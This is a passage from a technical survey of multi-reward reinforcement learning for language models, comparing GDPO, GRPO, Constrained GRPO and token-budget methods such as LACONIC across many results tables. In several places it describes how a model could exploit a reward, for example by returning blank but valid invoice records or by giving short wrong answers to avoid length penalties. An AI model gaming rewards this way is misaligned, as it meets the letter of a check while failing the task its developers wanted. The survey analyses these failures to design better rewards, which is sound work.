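| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
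| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4.6-point gain is less than one and a half problems. On MATH, an easier benchmark, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and over-length answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

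Liu and colleagues conclude that models respond more predictably to the weight with the gate in place. This holds for GRPO, whose over-length share rises with each reduction in the weight, but with GDPO nearly all of the increase comes as the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.75.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, also advises giving auxiliary rewards only for correct answers. *MATCH* (2026) gates part of the correctness reward itself, rewarding parameters only if the tool's name is right. Without this gate, a model that wrongly called a function that cancels payments would still be rewarded for passing it the right invoice number and total. *MATCH* also adds a small fixed reward for format, which doesn't depend on the tool's name being right.

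### Gating when the contract comes first

Gating the length reward on correctness gives correctness priority. For the invoice company, the format has priority, so the content reward has to count only when the format is valid. The table compares the options when content and format are each worth 1.

| Record | Plain sum | Format paid only if content is right | Content paid only if format is valid |
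|---|---|---|---|
| Right content, valid format | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right content, broken format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong content, valid format | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong content, broken format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company copied Liu and colleagues' gate, nothing would discourage the model from breaking the format on invoices it gets wrong. Rewarding content only in valid records fixes this. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) use this order for code, where a program must have valid syntax before it can earn a reward for compiling, then for running, then for passing the tests. One baseline in *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) is harsher and scores every format violation −1.

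This gate gives no credit for good content in an invalid record, so a model that almost never produces valid records may need fine-tuning first. A blank but valid record still earns the format reward, which is a reason to keep that reward small. The gate also puts validity ahead of content without setting a violation rate. In the two-behaviour example, training would therefore select B, and the company would lose the 1.75 points of accuracy that the best mixture within the 5% limit adds.

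Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, apply the priority after normalisation instead. They trained a model to talk to simulated dementia patients. If a safety judge flags a dialogue, the algorithm replaces the dialogue's advantage with a fixed negative number. Adding this rule to GDPO cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% and lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

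A veto of this kind still provides a training signal when every response in a group breaks the rule, whereas a gate inside the reward could give them all zero and so provide none. But the veto only pushes the model away from its current responses, without providing a better one to learn from. The fixed number must also be lower than any advantage a permitted response can get, or training could punish a poor but permitted response more than a violation.

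### Independent tests and criticisms

The abstract of the GDPO paper states that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO", but the results in the paper's tables are more mixed. With the plain length reward, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of five mathematics benchmarks for the 7B model. For Qwen3-4B, it was slightly more accurate on two and tied on a third. Its largest lead was 0.9 points, and GDPO had fewer over-length answers every time. In coding with three rewards, GRPO passed slightly more tests on two of four benchmarks and tied on another, while GDPO had fewer bugs and fewer over-length answers on all four. The evidence that GDPO controls the constraints better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

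Other groups have since compared the two methods. Montero and colleagues, at Apple, repeated the tool-calling recipe with five runs per method. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar recipe and a newer version of the leaderboard. Hu and colleagues tested code generation with seven rewards. The leaderboard scores below cover different sets of tasks, so they can only be compared within a row.

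| Test | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Montero and colleagues | 1.5B | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| | 3B | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, He and colleagues | 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO's advantage in accuracy is small at best. Its clearest independent success is in Song and colleagues' dialogues, where it reached a care quality of 0.74 with 7.6% violations, compared with 0.67 and 11.5% for GRPO. But Verma tried four variants of GDPO, and all failed.

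GDPO did worst in Montero and colleagues' medical tests, which used 5 to 17 rewards per prompt. On a weighted sum, the best version of the 14B model from each run averaged 0.207 with GDPO and 0.232 with GRPO. But they had applied the weights before normalisation, so the weights had no effect in GDPO. In a single run with a 7B model, applying the weights after normalisation raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213.

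The main theoretical objection to GDPO is that it can amplify noise. Once the model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between responses are often random, and GDPO scales them up to the same size as meaningful ones. In an example from He and colleagues, fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41 and reverse the order of two responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise in GRPO as well. *Plan-R1* (2025), which covers vehicle planning, argues that this kind of rescaling distorts training when reward sizes express priorities.

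The objection is weaker when a parser reads the output, because even a rare format violation is a real one. Some of the proposed remedies would therefore weaken an output contract. He and colleagues, for example, weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a 0-or-1 format reward, this ratio is 1 when half the outputs are valid, 0.23 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%, so the format reward loses weight as violations become rare. This saves effort if 95% validity is good enough, but makes a stricter limit harder to meet.

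Song and colleagues replace the normalised scores with ranks. In a group of four, a valid and an invalid response then differ by 1.33 no matter how many of the four are invalid, so the penalty for a violation stays constant.

Montero and colleagues found that GDPO's format score levelled off before full compliance, and they suspect that high correctness rewards were making up for broken formats. Their own method replaces the average of the normalised rewards with a "soft minimum", which gives more weight to the lowest reward. A response with normalised rewards of 1 for correctness and −1.5 for format has an average of −0.25, but a soft minimum of −0.89 at their tool-calling setting. With this method, the format score improved faster in training, while accuracy on the leaderboard stayed about the same.

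## Format adherence as a constraint in Constrained GRPO

GDPO normalises each reward separately, but the designer still has to choose the weights. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use a primal-dual loop to set them. In their method, Constrained GRPO, the designer sets a limit for each requirement, such as at most 5% malformed records, and the loop adjusts the weights until the model meets the limits. They found that the loop works poorly if GRPO normalises rewards in its usual way.

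### Limits stated as rates

The practice of writing each limit as a rate comes from work on video games. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights for each. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that respected both limits and was good at reaching the goal. When they added a third limit, on running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did.

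Roy and colleagues gave each behaviour a cost of 0 or 1, so that the designer could state each threshold as a frequency. With other kinds of cost, engineers may have to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what values are typical. Roy and colleagues count time steps, while Girgis and colleagues count whole responses, so the violation rate in Constrained GRPO is the share of responses that violate a constraint.

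Both methods also make the multipliers and the reward's weight sum to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z_R) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), with λ_R = 1 − Σₖ λₖ.

Training adjusts the numbers z. In the two-behaviour example, the multiplier of 0.35 would become weights of 0.26 on format and 0.74 on content, since 0.26 is about 0.35 times 0.74.

Roy and colleagues introduced this step because a constraint that takes a long time to satisfy can drive an ordinary multiplier very high. To show this, they gave a character the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers, but performance collapsed with ordinary ones.

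However, when the weights must sum to 1, a constraint that the model can't meet takes weight away from everything else. With five limits at once, the character stayed within all of them but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The invoice company could similarly set a minimum rate of correct content, so that a strict format limit doesn't take too much weight away from content.

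### How summing first couples the multipliers

The simplest way to use multipliers with GRPO is to combine the reward and costs of each response into one number,

Sᵢ = λ_R Rᵢ − Σₖ λₖ Cₖ,ᵢ,

and then normalise S within the group. To see what this does, write Z for a signal after separate normalisation, so that its distance from the group's mean is σZ, where σ is its standard deviation. Substituting this into S and dividing by the standard deviation of S gives

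Aᵢ = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R,ᵢ − Σₖ (λₖ σₖ / σ_S) Zₖ,ᵢ.

The terms in brackets are the effective weights. They favour signals that vary a lot within the group, and they share the denominator σ_S, which depends on every multiplier and on the correlations between the signals.

Suppose the invoice model writes eight records for one invoice. Half score 1 for content and half score 0.8. Half break the format, half exceed a length limit, and every combination occurs once, so the signals are uncorrelated. The standard deviations are 0.1 for content and 0.5 each for format and length violations. For simplicity, we fix the content weight at 1 and the length multiplier at 0.2. The table shows the effect of raising the format multiplier from 0.2 to 1.

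| Method | Format multiplier | Effective weight of content | Effective weight of format | Effective weight of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then normalise | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sum, then normalise | 1 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Normalise, then sum | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Normalise, then sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

When GRPO sums first, multiplying the format multiplier by five raises format's effective weight by only two thirds, and it cuts the weights of content and length by two thirds. Girgis and colleagues prove the general result by differentiating the policy update. If g is the update (before clipping) and Nₖ is the part that comes from cost k before normalisation, then

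∂g/∂λₖ = −Nₖ/σ_S + g · Cov(S, Cₖ)/σ_S².

The first term is the intended effect. The second rescales the whole update, including the parts from the reward and the other constraints.

Within this group, content and length still have equal weights, because the shared denominator scales both equally. The balance changes across the batch, since σ_S differs between groups. On an invoice where all eight records parse, content would have an effective weight of 0.71 regardless of the format multiplier. On an invoice where only the format varies, format would have an effective weight of 1 with any positive multiplier, even 0.001, so lowering the multiplier would not relax the constraint.

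Constrained GRPO normalises each signal first and applies the multipliers afterwards:

Aᵢ = λ_R Z_R,ᵢ − Σₖ λₖ Zₖ,ᵢ.

Since the multipliers still sum to 1, raising one lowers the others, but by the same proportion in every group.

A small experiment shows the difference. An agent had to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid in which a fifth of the squares were lava, and stop to recharge its battery. Stepping on lava and having a nearly empty battery were each limited to 1%. When GRPO summed before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. When it normalised first, the rates rose towards their limits, and results varied less across the five runs.

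With fixed weights, summing first almost eliminated lava visits even at a lava weight of 0.01, and the agent reached the goal less often. The formula suggests this happened because all attempts in a group get the same goal reward when they all succeed or all fail, so the lava and battery costs then determine the advantages almost regardless of their weights.

### What the correction gives up

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected form doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. A multiplier no longer sets a fixed penalty per violation, because the penalty also depends on how many responses in the group break the rule, as in GDPO. The invoice company therefore couldn't use the final multiplier to decide whether relaxing its limit was worthwhile, as it could with the multiplier of 0.35.

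The threshold still means the same thing under the normalisation, because the multiplier update still compares the measured violation rate with it. The multiplier can settle at a positive value only if the measured rate equals the threshold. The normalisation can affect which policy training reaches at that rate and how much reward that policy earns.

### The grade-school maths experiment

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The objective was short responses, and the constraints were correctness, format and giving a whole number. They explain that the correctness threshold is meant to stop the model from giving up correct answers to shorten its responses, and doesn't mean that correctness matters only up to that point.

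The rivals were GDPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The last column gives the average response length.

| Model | Method | Format | Correct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO-Lagrangian | 88.6% | 60.4% | 347 |
| | GDPO | 95.3% | 62.9% | 297 |
| | Constrained GRPO, summing first | 93.4% | 64.0% | 247 |
| | Constrained GRPO | 95.3% | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3B | PPO-Lagrangian | 75.9% | 64.2% | 753 |
| | GDPO | 91.1% | 77.0% | 330 |
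| | Constrained GRPO, summing first | 96.5% | 75.1% | 335 |
| | Constrained GRPO | 98.7% | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7B | PPO-Lagrangian | 98.0% | 89.1% | 328 |
| | GDPO | 99.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| | Constrained GRPO, summing first | 98.8% | 73.1% | 120 |
| | Constrained GRPO | 98.9% | 88.7% | 257 |

Constrained GRPO was more accurate than GDPO at every model size, and its format scores were at least as good except at 7B, where GDPO led by 0.1 points. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO at 7B. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so GDPO's format lead at 7B amounts to about one response and PPO-Lagrangian's accuracy lead to about five. At 1.5B, GDPO also produced valid whole numbers more often than Constrained GRPO (98.1% versus 96.6%).

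At 7B, GDPO's responses were half as long as those of Constrained GRPO and much less accurate. GDPO has no minimum for correctness, so its balance between length and accuracy depends on weights chosen in advance. A lower weight on length might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that stating a threshold is convenient than that learned weights beat well-chosen fixed ones.

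The appendix sets thresholds of 99% for format and 99% for whole numbers, and correctness thresholds of 75% for the 1.5B model, 90% for the 3B model and 95% for the 7B model. Girgis and colleagues report that all nine were met during training, but on the test problems Constrained GRPO met only two, those for whole numbers at 3B and 7B. Format was within sampling error of its threshold at 3B and 7B but clearly below it at 1.5B. Correctness fell short by 4 points at 1.5B, 10 at 3B and 6 at 7B.

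They call this a small shift, which is fair for format but not for correctness. The models trained on the same problems four times, so they may have memorised some answers. The format rule is the same for every problem, so it should carry over better. Even so, enforcing a limit on training prompts doesn't guarantee that it holds on new ones, so the invoice company would have to measure its violation rate on fresh invoices.

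### Driving, and the all-or-nothing reward

In the second main experiment, a 3B vision-language model planned four seconds of driving and wrote the route as text. The NAVSIM-v2 benchmark scores a plan by averaging progress, comfort and similar measures, then multiplying that average by pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding at-fault collisions and staying in the drivable area, so failing any check makes the score zero.

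One baseline used this score as the reward. For Constrained GRPO, Girgis and colleagues used the average as the reward and required a 99% pass rate on each of three checks: collisions, drivable area and driving direction. The table gives the main score on real scenes and on synthetic scenes that start from a bad position. The last three columns are for the real scenes.

| Method | Score, real | Score, synthetic | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
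|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, summing first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Constrained GRPO scored best on real scenes, and PPO-Lagrangian scored best on synthetic ones. Constrained GRPO missed all three targets. Its drivable-area compliance was the furthest from 99%, at 92.8%, and fell to 83.0% on the synthetic scenes. PPO-Lagrangian avoided collisions more reliably but made less progress.

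The version that summed before normalising had the same fault as in the grid experiment. During training, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet compliance never reached 99%. Progress kept increasing even though the reward's weight was close to zero. When every plan in a group passes the checks, only progress and comfort vary, and normalisation scales their differences back up, which cancels the effect of the small weight.

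Training directly on the benchmark's own score lowered that score from 0.651 to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues explain that a single failed check removes all information about the rest of the plan. If all 16 plans in a group fail some check, GRPO learns nothing from the scene. If all pass, the advantages depend only on progress and comfort, however small the differences. The model could therefore learn to drive faster on easy scenes without learning to avoid mistakes on hard ones. This fits the results, since both progress and collisions increased. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPO doesn't normalise within groups and scored only 0.589 with the same reward.

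In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem of missing information by having a small policy fill in the blanks of a short program that must pass 60 checks. With a reward only for passing every check, GRPO never reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, even after 512,000 attempts. With a reward for the share of checks passed, it reached that level in 7 of 15 runs. Their method learns only from pairs in which one program passes every check the other passes and at least one more. It reached that level in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 attempts. In easier versions, where the policy wrote correct programs by chance, GRPO could also learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

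*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample from simulated driving. Its reward is the share of the route completed. Minor violations reduce it by a factor, and a collision ends the episode. With PPO and small batches, this reward scored 21 out of 100, compared with 34 for a detailed reward with many terms. With batches four times as large, it scored 38 and the detailed reward scored 2. With further increases in scale, to 300 million simulator steps, it reached 64.

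Jaeger and colleagues' design is less severe than an all-or-nothing score because a car that crashes keeps the reward for the distance it has covered. They also advise keeping a penalty factor above zero if the agent can't avoid the violation early in training. The driving model in the Constrained GRPO experiment received neither kind of partial credit, and it trained on only about 350,000 sampled plans.

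An all-or-nothing reward may suit an invoice model that already produces valid JSON most of the time, but not one that still fails a complex schema on nearly every attempt.

### Learned and fixed multipliers

The maths results from Girgis and colleagues don't separate the effect of normalising first from that of learning the multipliers. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *Faithful GRPO*, an independent paper with nearly the same design. They trained a 7B model to answer questions about images, with constraints that required its reasoning to support its answer in 95% of cases and to describe the image accurately.

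| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no constraints | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| GRPO, extra rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied together | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalising first, fixed multipliers of 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Normalising first, learned multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the rewards, another form of gating, gave the lowest accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues point out that most of the improvement came from normalising first. Learning the multipliers added 0.9 points of accuracy and slightly increased contradictions, which stayed well within the limit. A primal-dual method should trade unneeded compliance for reward in this way. However, the model's statements about the image were accurate 86% of the time, below the 95% threshold.

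They also had to decide which responses count towards a limit, and they measured consistency only on correct answers. Otherwise, a model could meet the limit with wrong answers that followed from wrong reasoning. A model could exploit a format limit in a similar way by returning blank invoice records.

In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Constrained GRPO to language models acting as family doctors. The software blocked any action that the clinical workflow didn't allow, so the training constraints could address errors of judgement, such as failing to refer a patient to a specialist. Training with constraints improved on ordinary reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues describe the result as still far from clinically acceptable safety. An invoice system could similarly enforce JSON syntax with constrained decoding and use training constraints for requirements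 that a grammar can't express.

### Several requirements in one prompt

An output contract often contains several checks, and the share of responses that fail at least one can exceed the limit set on each. *ConstrainedSQL*, the 2025 work on database queries, rewards a query that returns the right result and sets five constraints, each with a threshold of 95%. The response must have the right format and exceed a minimum length, the query must run, and the other two rules govern how much of the response the answer and the query take up. If the five kinds of failure never coincide, all five limits can hold while a quarter of responses break at least one rule. To ensure that 95% of responses pass every check, the developers could set each threshold to 99%, or assign a single cost of 1 to any response that breaks a rule and limit the average cost to 5%.

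The method uses the plain primal-dual loop and gives GRPO the summed Lagrangian, so the multipliers can interfere with one another as described above. Training used 5,000 examples. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of the *ConstrainedSQL* team's reproduction of SQL-R1, which uses hand-designed rewards.

| Benchmark | SQL-R1, 3B | ConstrainedSQL, 3B | SQL-R1, 7B | ConstrainedSQL, 7B |
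|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development set | 79.3% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| Spider, test set | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 86.7% |
| BIRD, development set | 51.3% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 61.9% |

The SQL-R1 paper had reported somewhat better results in several cases, including 63.1% on BIRD with the 7B model, compared with 61.9% for ConstrainedSQL. The gain in accuracy is therefore modest, though ConstrainedSQL didn't need hand-tuned weights. The ConstrainedSQL paper shows compliance with the constraints only as training curves, so it is unclear whether the 95% limits hold on new questions.

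*MDP-GRPO* has no limits at all. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, trained small models on prompts with one to six checkable requirements, such as a fixed closing phrase or a forbidden word. The reward is the share of requirements met. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues keep this reward and make three main changes to GRPO:

- They sample the responses in a group at different temperatures, which makes them more varied.
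- They add an absolute score to the advantage, so a group with identical rewards still provides a signal.
- They cap large advantages and make losses count more than gains.

On the paper's own test set, the share of prompts for which Gemma-2-2B met every requirement rose from 18.8% before training to 29.0% with GRPO and 32.8% with the full method. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 20.8%, 24.8% and 25.2%. With groups of eight, at least one partial version of the method beat the full one on this strict measure in each of the six combinations of model and benchmark, so the parts don't combine especially well.

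The Gemma model met 70% of individual requirements on average but satisfied the whole prompt only a third of the time. A reward for the average share of requirements met doesn't single out the one that keeps failing. Yamashita and colleagues saw an extreme case at one point in training, when programs rewarded for their share of passed checks passed 98% on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. If that check had been a separate constraint, its multiplier would have kept rising.

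The absolute score in MDP-GRPO is also badly placed for a strict contract. For a prompt with C requirements, of which a response meets a share r, it is

δ = 2√C · (r − 0.5).

A response that meets half the requirements counts as neutral. If every response in a group meets three of four requirements, each gets a δ of +1 and, at the default settings, a final advantage of about +0.17. Training would then reinforce these responses, even though they all break the contract. For payment software, only a response that meets every requirement should score above zero.

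Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues address a weakness that Constrained GRPO still has. When every response in a group breaks the format, the format cost has no effect, whatever the multiplier. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, instead add a penalty after normalisation and raise it whenever too few attempts satisfy the constraint. They trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had to finish a trip with its battery near a set charge. The controller's sustained success rate averaged 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian.

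## Token budgets for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This often improves the answer, but it takes time and money, so a company may want to limit the number of tokens. The GDPO experiments rewarded answers for staying under 4,000 tokens (see "Adding a format reward to a correctness reward in tool calling"), but with such a reward, an answer of 4,001 tokens scores the same for length as one of 15,000. A penalty can instead grow with the number of tokens over the limit.

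Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a primal-dual loop for this. Their method maximises the share of correct answers subject to

E[L] ≤ B,

where L is the length of an answer in tokens and B is the budget. They limit the average, so that the model can spend more tokens on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic.

### A cost that starts at the budget

The standard Lagrangian gives each answer a reward of

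r − λ · (L − B)/B,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.75. Below the budget, however, the cost is negative and turns into a bonus, so a wrong answer of ten tokens scores almost 0.5. If the model has a 40% chance of solving a hard problem in 2,000 tokens, trying earns 0.4 on average, and writing a few words and giving up earns more.

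GRPO's normalisation adds to the problem. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest advantage, however small λ is (see "Format adherence as a constraint in Constrained GRPO").

Liu and colleagues saw such a collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a budget of 550 tokens. Training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%, and the average answer shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered.

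LACONIC avoids the collapse with a clipped cost, which is zero up to the budget:

c = max(0, (L − B)/B).

An answer of 1,000 tokens now has the same cost as one of 2,000, and the ten-token wrong answer scores 0. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the two costs led to almost the same final accuracy (37.2%) and length, so clipping mainly made training more stable. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, clipping also improved the result, giving 48.3% accuracy with 2,119 tokens, compared with 47.4% with 3,281 for the linear cost.

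### Updating the multiplier and capping it

After each batch, the algorithm compares the average length L̄ with the budget and sets

λ ← clip(λ + η (L̄/B − 1), 0, Λ),

where clip keeps λ between 0 and a cap Λ. With η = 0.002 and an average of 3,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.001. The update uses the ordinary average length, because a multiplier that followed the clipped cost could never fall, as with a threshold of zero. If the average stays under the budget for long enough, λ reaches zero and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

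The cap protects long correct answers. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0, while a correct answer over the budget scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B. The correct answer scores higher only if

λ < B/(L − B).

This condition is strictest for the longest answer that the training software allows, L_max, so Liu and colleagues propose

Λ = B/(L_max − B).

With B = 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1. At λ = 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a short wrong one. At λ = 1.5, it scores −0.5, and any correct answer longer than 3,333 tokens scores less than a short wrong one. If a group at λ = 1.5 contains one correct answer of 3,900 tokens and several short wrong ones, GRPO makes the correct answer less likely.

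The cap does not stop the model from giving up on hard problems, because LACONIC also penalizes wrong answers for their excess length. Suppose a problem can't be solved in fewer than 3,500 tokens. At λ = 0.5, a 3,500-token attempt incurs a penalty of 0.375 whether or not it succeeds, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 37.5%. At λ = 1, the chance has to be above 75%.

A capped multiplier also can't force the model to stay within budget. If longer answers gain more reward from accuracy than they lose to the penalty, the average length stays over budget even with λ at its cap. The largest possible penalty per excess token is Λ/B = 1/(L_max − B), which is 0.0005 for a budget of 2,000 tokens but only 0.00033 for a budget of 1,000, so tighter budgets have weaker maximum penalties. The convergence proof in *LACONIC* assumes that the average length is within budget when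 λ is at its cap, so it doesn't show whether a company's budget is achievable.

### How much accuracy the guarantee allows training to lose

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy lost through clipping, for idealised training that finds the best policy at every λ. The loss is at most the final λ times the average clipped cost of the best policy within the budget.

The worst case for the clipped cost is a policy that writes 4,000 tokens half the time and nothing the other half, for an average length of 2,000 and an average clipped cost of 0.5. With λ at its cap of 1, the guarantee permits a loss of 0.5, or B/L_max in general. A model that could have answered half the problems correctly might answer none and still satisfy the guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe the bound as conservative.

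Substituting the final λ makes the bound more useful. If λ ends at 0.05 and the best policy's average clipped cost is 0.2, the loss from clipping is at most one percentage point, and it is zero if λ ends at zero.

### Results on mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000. They allowed 32,000 tokens in testing.

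LACONIC was compared with three kinds of fixed length control. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a target length in the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, its "exact" version penalises any deviation from the target, while its "max" version sets a soft upper limit. Efficient-Reasoning uses a length penalty with a fixed coefficient. ThinkPrune cuts answers off at a limit that it lowers in stages. The first two result columns show averages over four benchmarks.

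| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.06% | 5,176 | 38.75% | 8,140 |
| GRPO | 48.40% | 3,484 | 29.58% | 6,122 |
| L1, exact | 44.56% | 3,904 | 22.02% | 4,138 |
| L1, max | 45.42% | 2,231 | 25.12% | 2,979 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.19% | 3,277 | 32.71% | 6,440 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 | 35.00% | 4,598 |
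| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 | 34.79% | 3,976 |

LACONIC came within 0.8 points of the base model's average accuracy with less than half the tokens. Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks, falling by 4 points on AIME and rising by 4 on Minerva. ThinkPrune was close behind overall and slightly ahead on AIME.

The 4,000-token maximum probably accounts for part of the saving. GRPO with the same maximum and no length penalty saved 1,692 tokens, and LACONIC saved 2,714. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues studied this effect in newer models in *Budget Internalization* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 4,000-token maximum and tested it on AIME. It was 34.8 points more accurate than the base model when allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when both were allowed 64,000. At the higher limit, its answers still averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the base model. The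 same effect may explain why GRPO lost 9 points on AIME in the table. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and length at several limits, because a test near the training maximum can miss the loss of accuracy at higher limits.

To check whether λ needs to adapt, Liu and colleagues also trained with fixed values and a budget of 1,000 tokens:

| Multiplier | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
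|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

At a similar length, the adaptive multiplier was 5.5 points more accurate than the fixed value of 0.05. This is a large gap, but only three fixed values were tested. The run in the first row used a multiplier of 0.001, which changes an answer's reward by at most 0.003. It should have been nearly identical to plain GRPO, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Either normalisation magnified the tiny penalty or results vary this much by chance. If it was chance, LACONIC's lead of 0.6 points over ThinkPrune means little.

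On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, a budget of 1,000 tokens reduced the average length from 2,042 tokens with GRPO to 1,096, and reduced accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%.

### What an average budget guarantees

LACONIC's answers on AIME averaged 3,976 tokens, almost twice the budget. The average across all four benchmarks also exceeded the budget, and the overshoot grew as the budget tightened. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, test answers averaged 1,643.

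During training, the average did stay near the budget. One likely reason for the difference is that the test problems were harder, especially on AIME. Another is that the training software cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, so an answer that would have run to 10,000 counted as 4,000 in the multiplier update. In testing, answers could run to their full length.

An average budget helps control the total bill. If a company's future problems resemble the training problems, a budget averaging 2,000 tokens per answer means 1,000 answers should use about 2 million tokens. But the budget doesn't limit individual answers (see "What an output contract is, and how it becomes a constraint in training"), and a service that cut off any answer at 2,000 tokens would lose many of the AIME solutions.

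Pooling can also hide violations when users set different budgets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that an agent could exceed tight budgets and offset this by staying under generous ones. They therefore learned a separate multiplier for each budget and capped each one at 1, so that a success over the budget never scores below a failure within it.

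Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget rewards on tasks such as using apps through code, and measured how far each fell short of the best method at each budget. The learned multiplier alone fell short by 7.5 percentage points on average. Adding a penalty for the amount over budget reduced this to 2.9. A simple gate, which rewards only successes within the budget, fell short by 3.3, so the learned multiplier added little beyond a fixed rule. They used one random seed per setting.

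### Other ways to protect correct answers

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a clipped length penalty with an adaptive multiplier. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, applies the length penalty, and clips the total to between −1 and 1. A correct answer can never score below a wrong one, whatever λ is. A wrong answer already scores −1, so extra length doesn't lower its score. The clipping removes LACONIC's incentive to give up on hard problems, but it also removes the pressure to shorten failed attempts.

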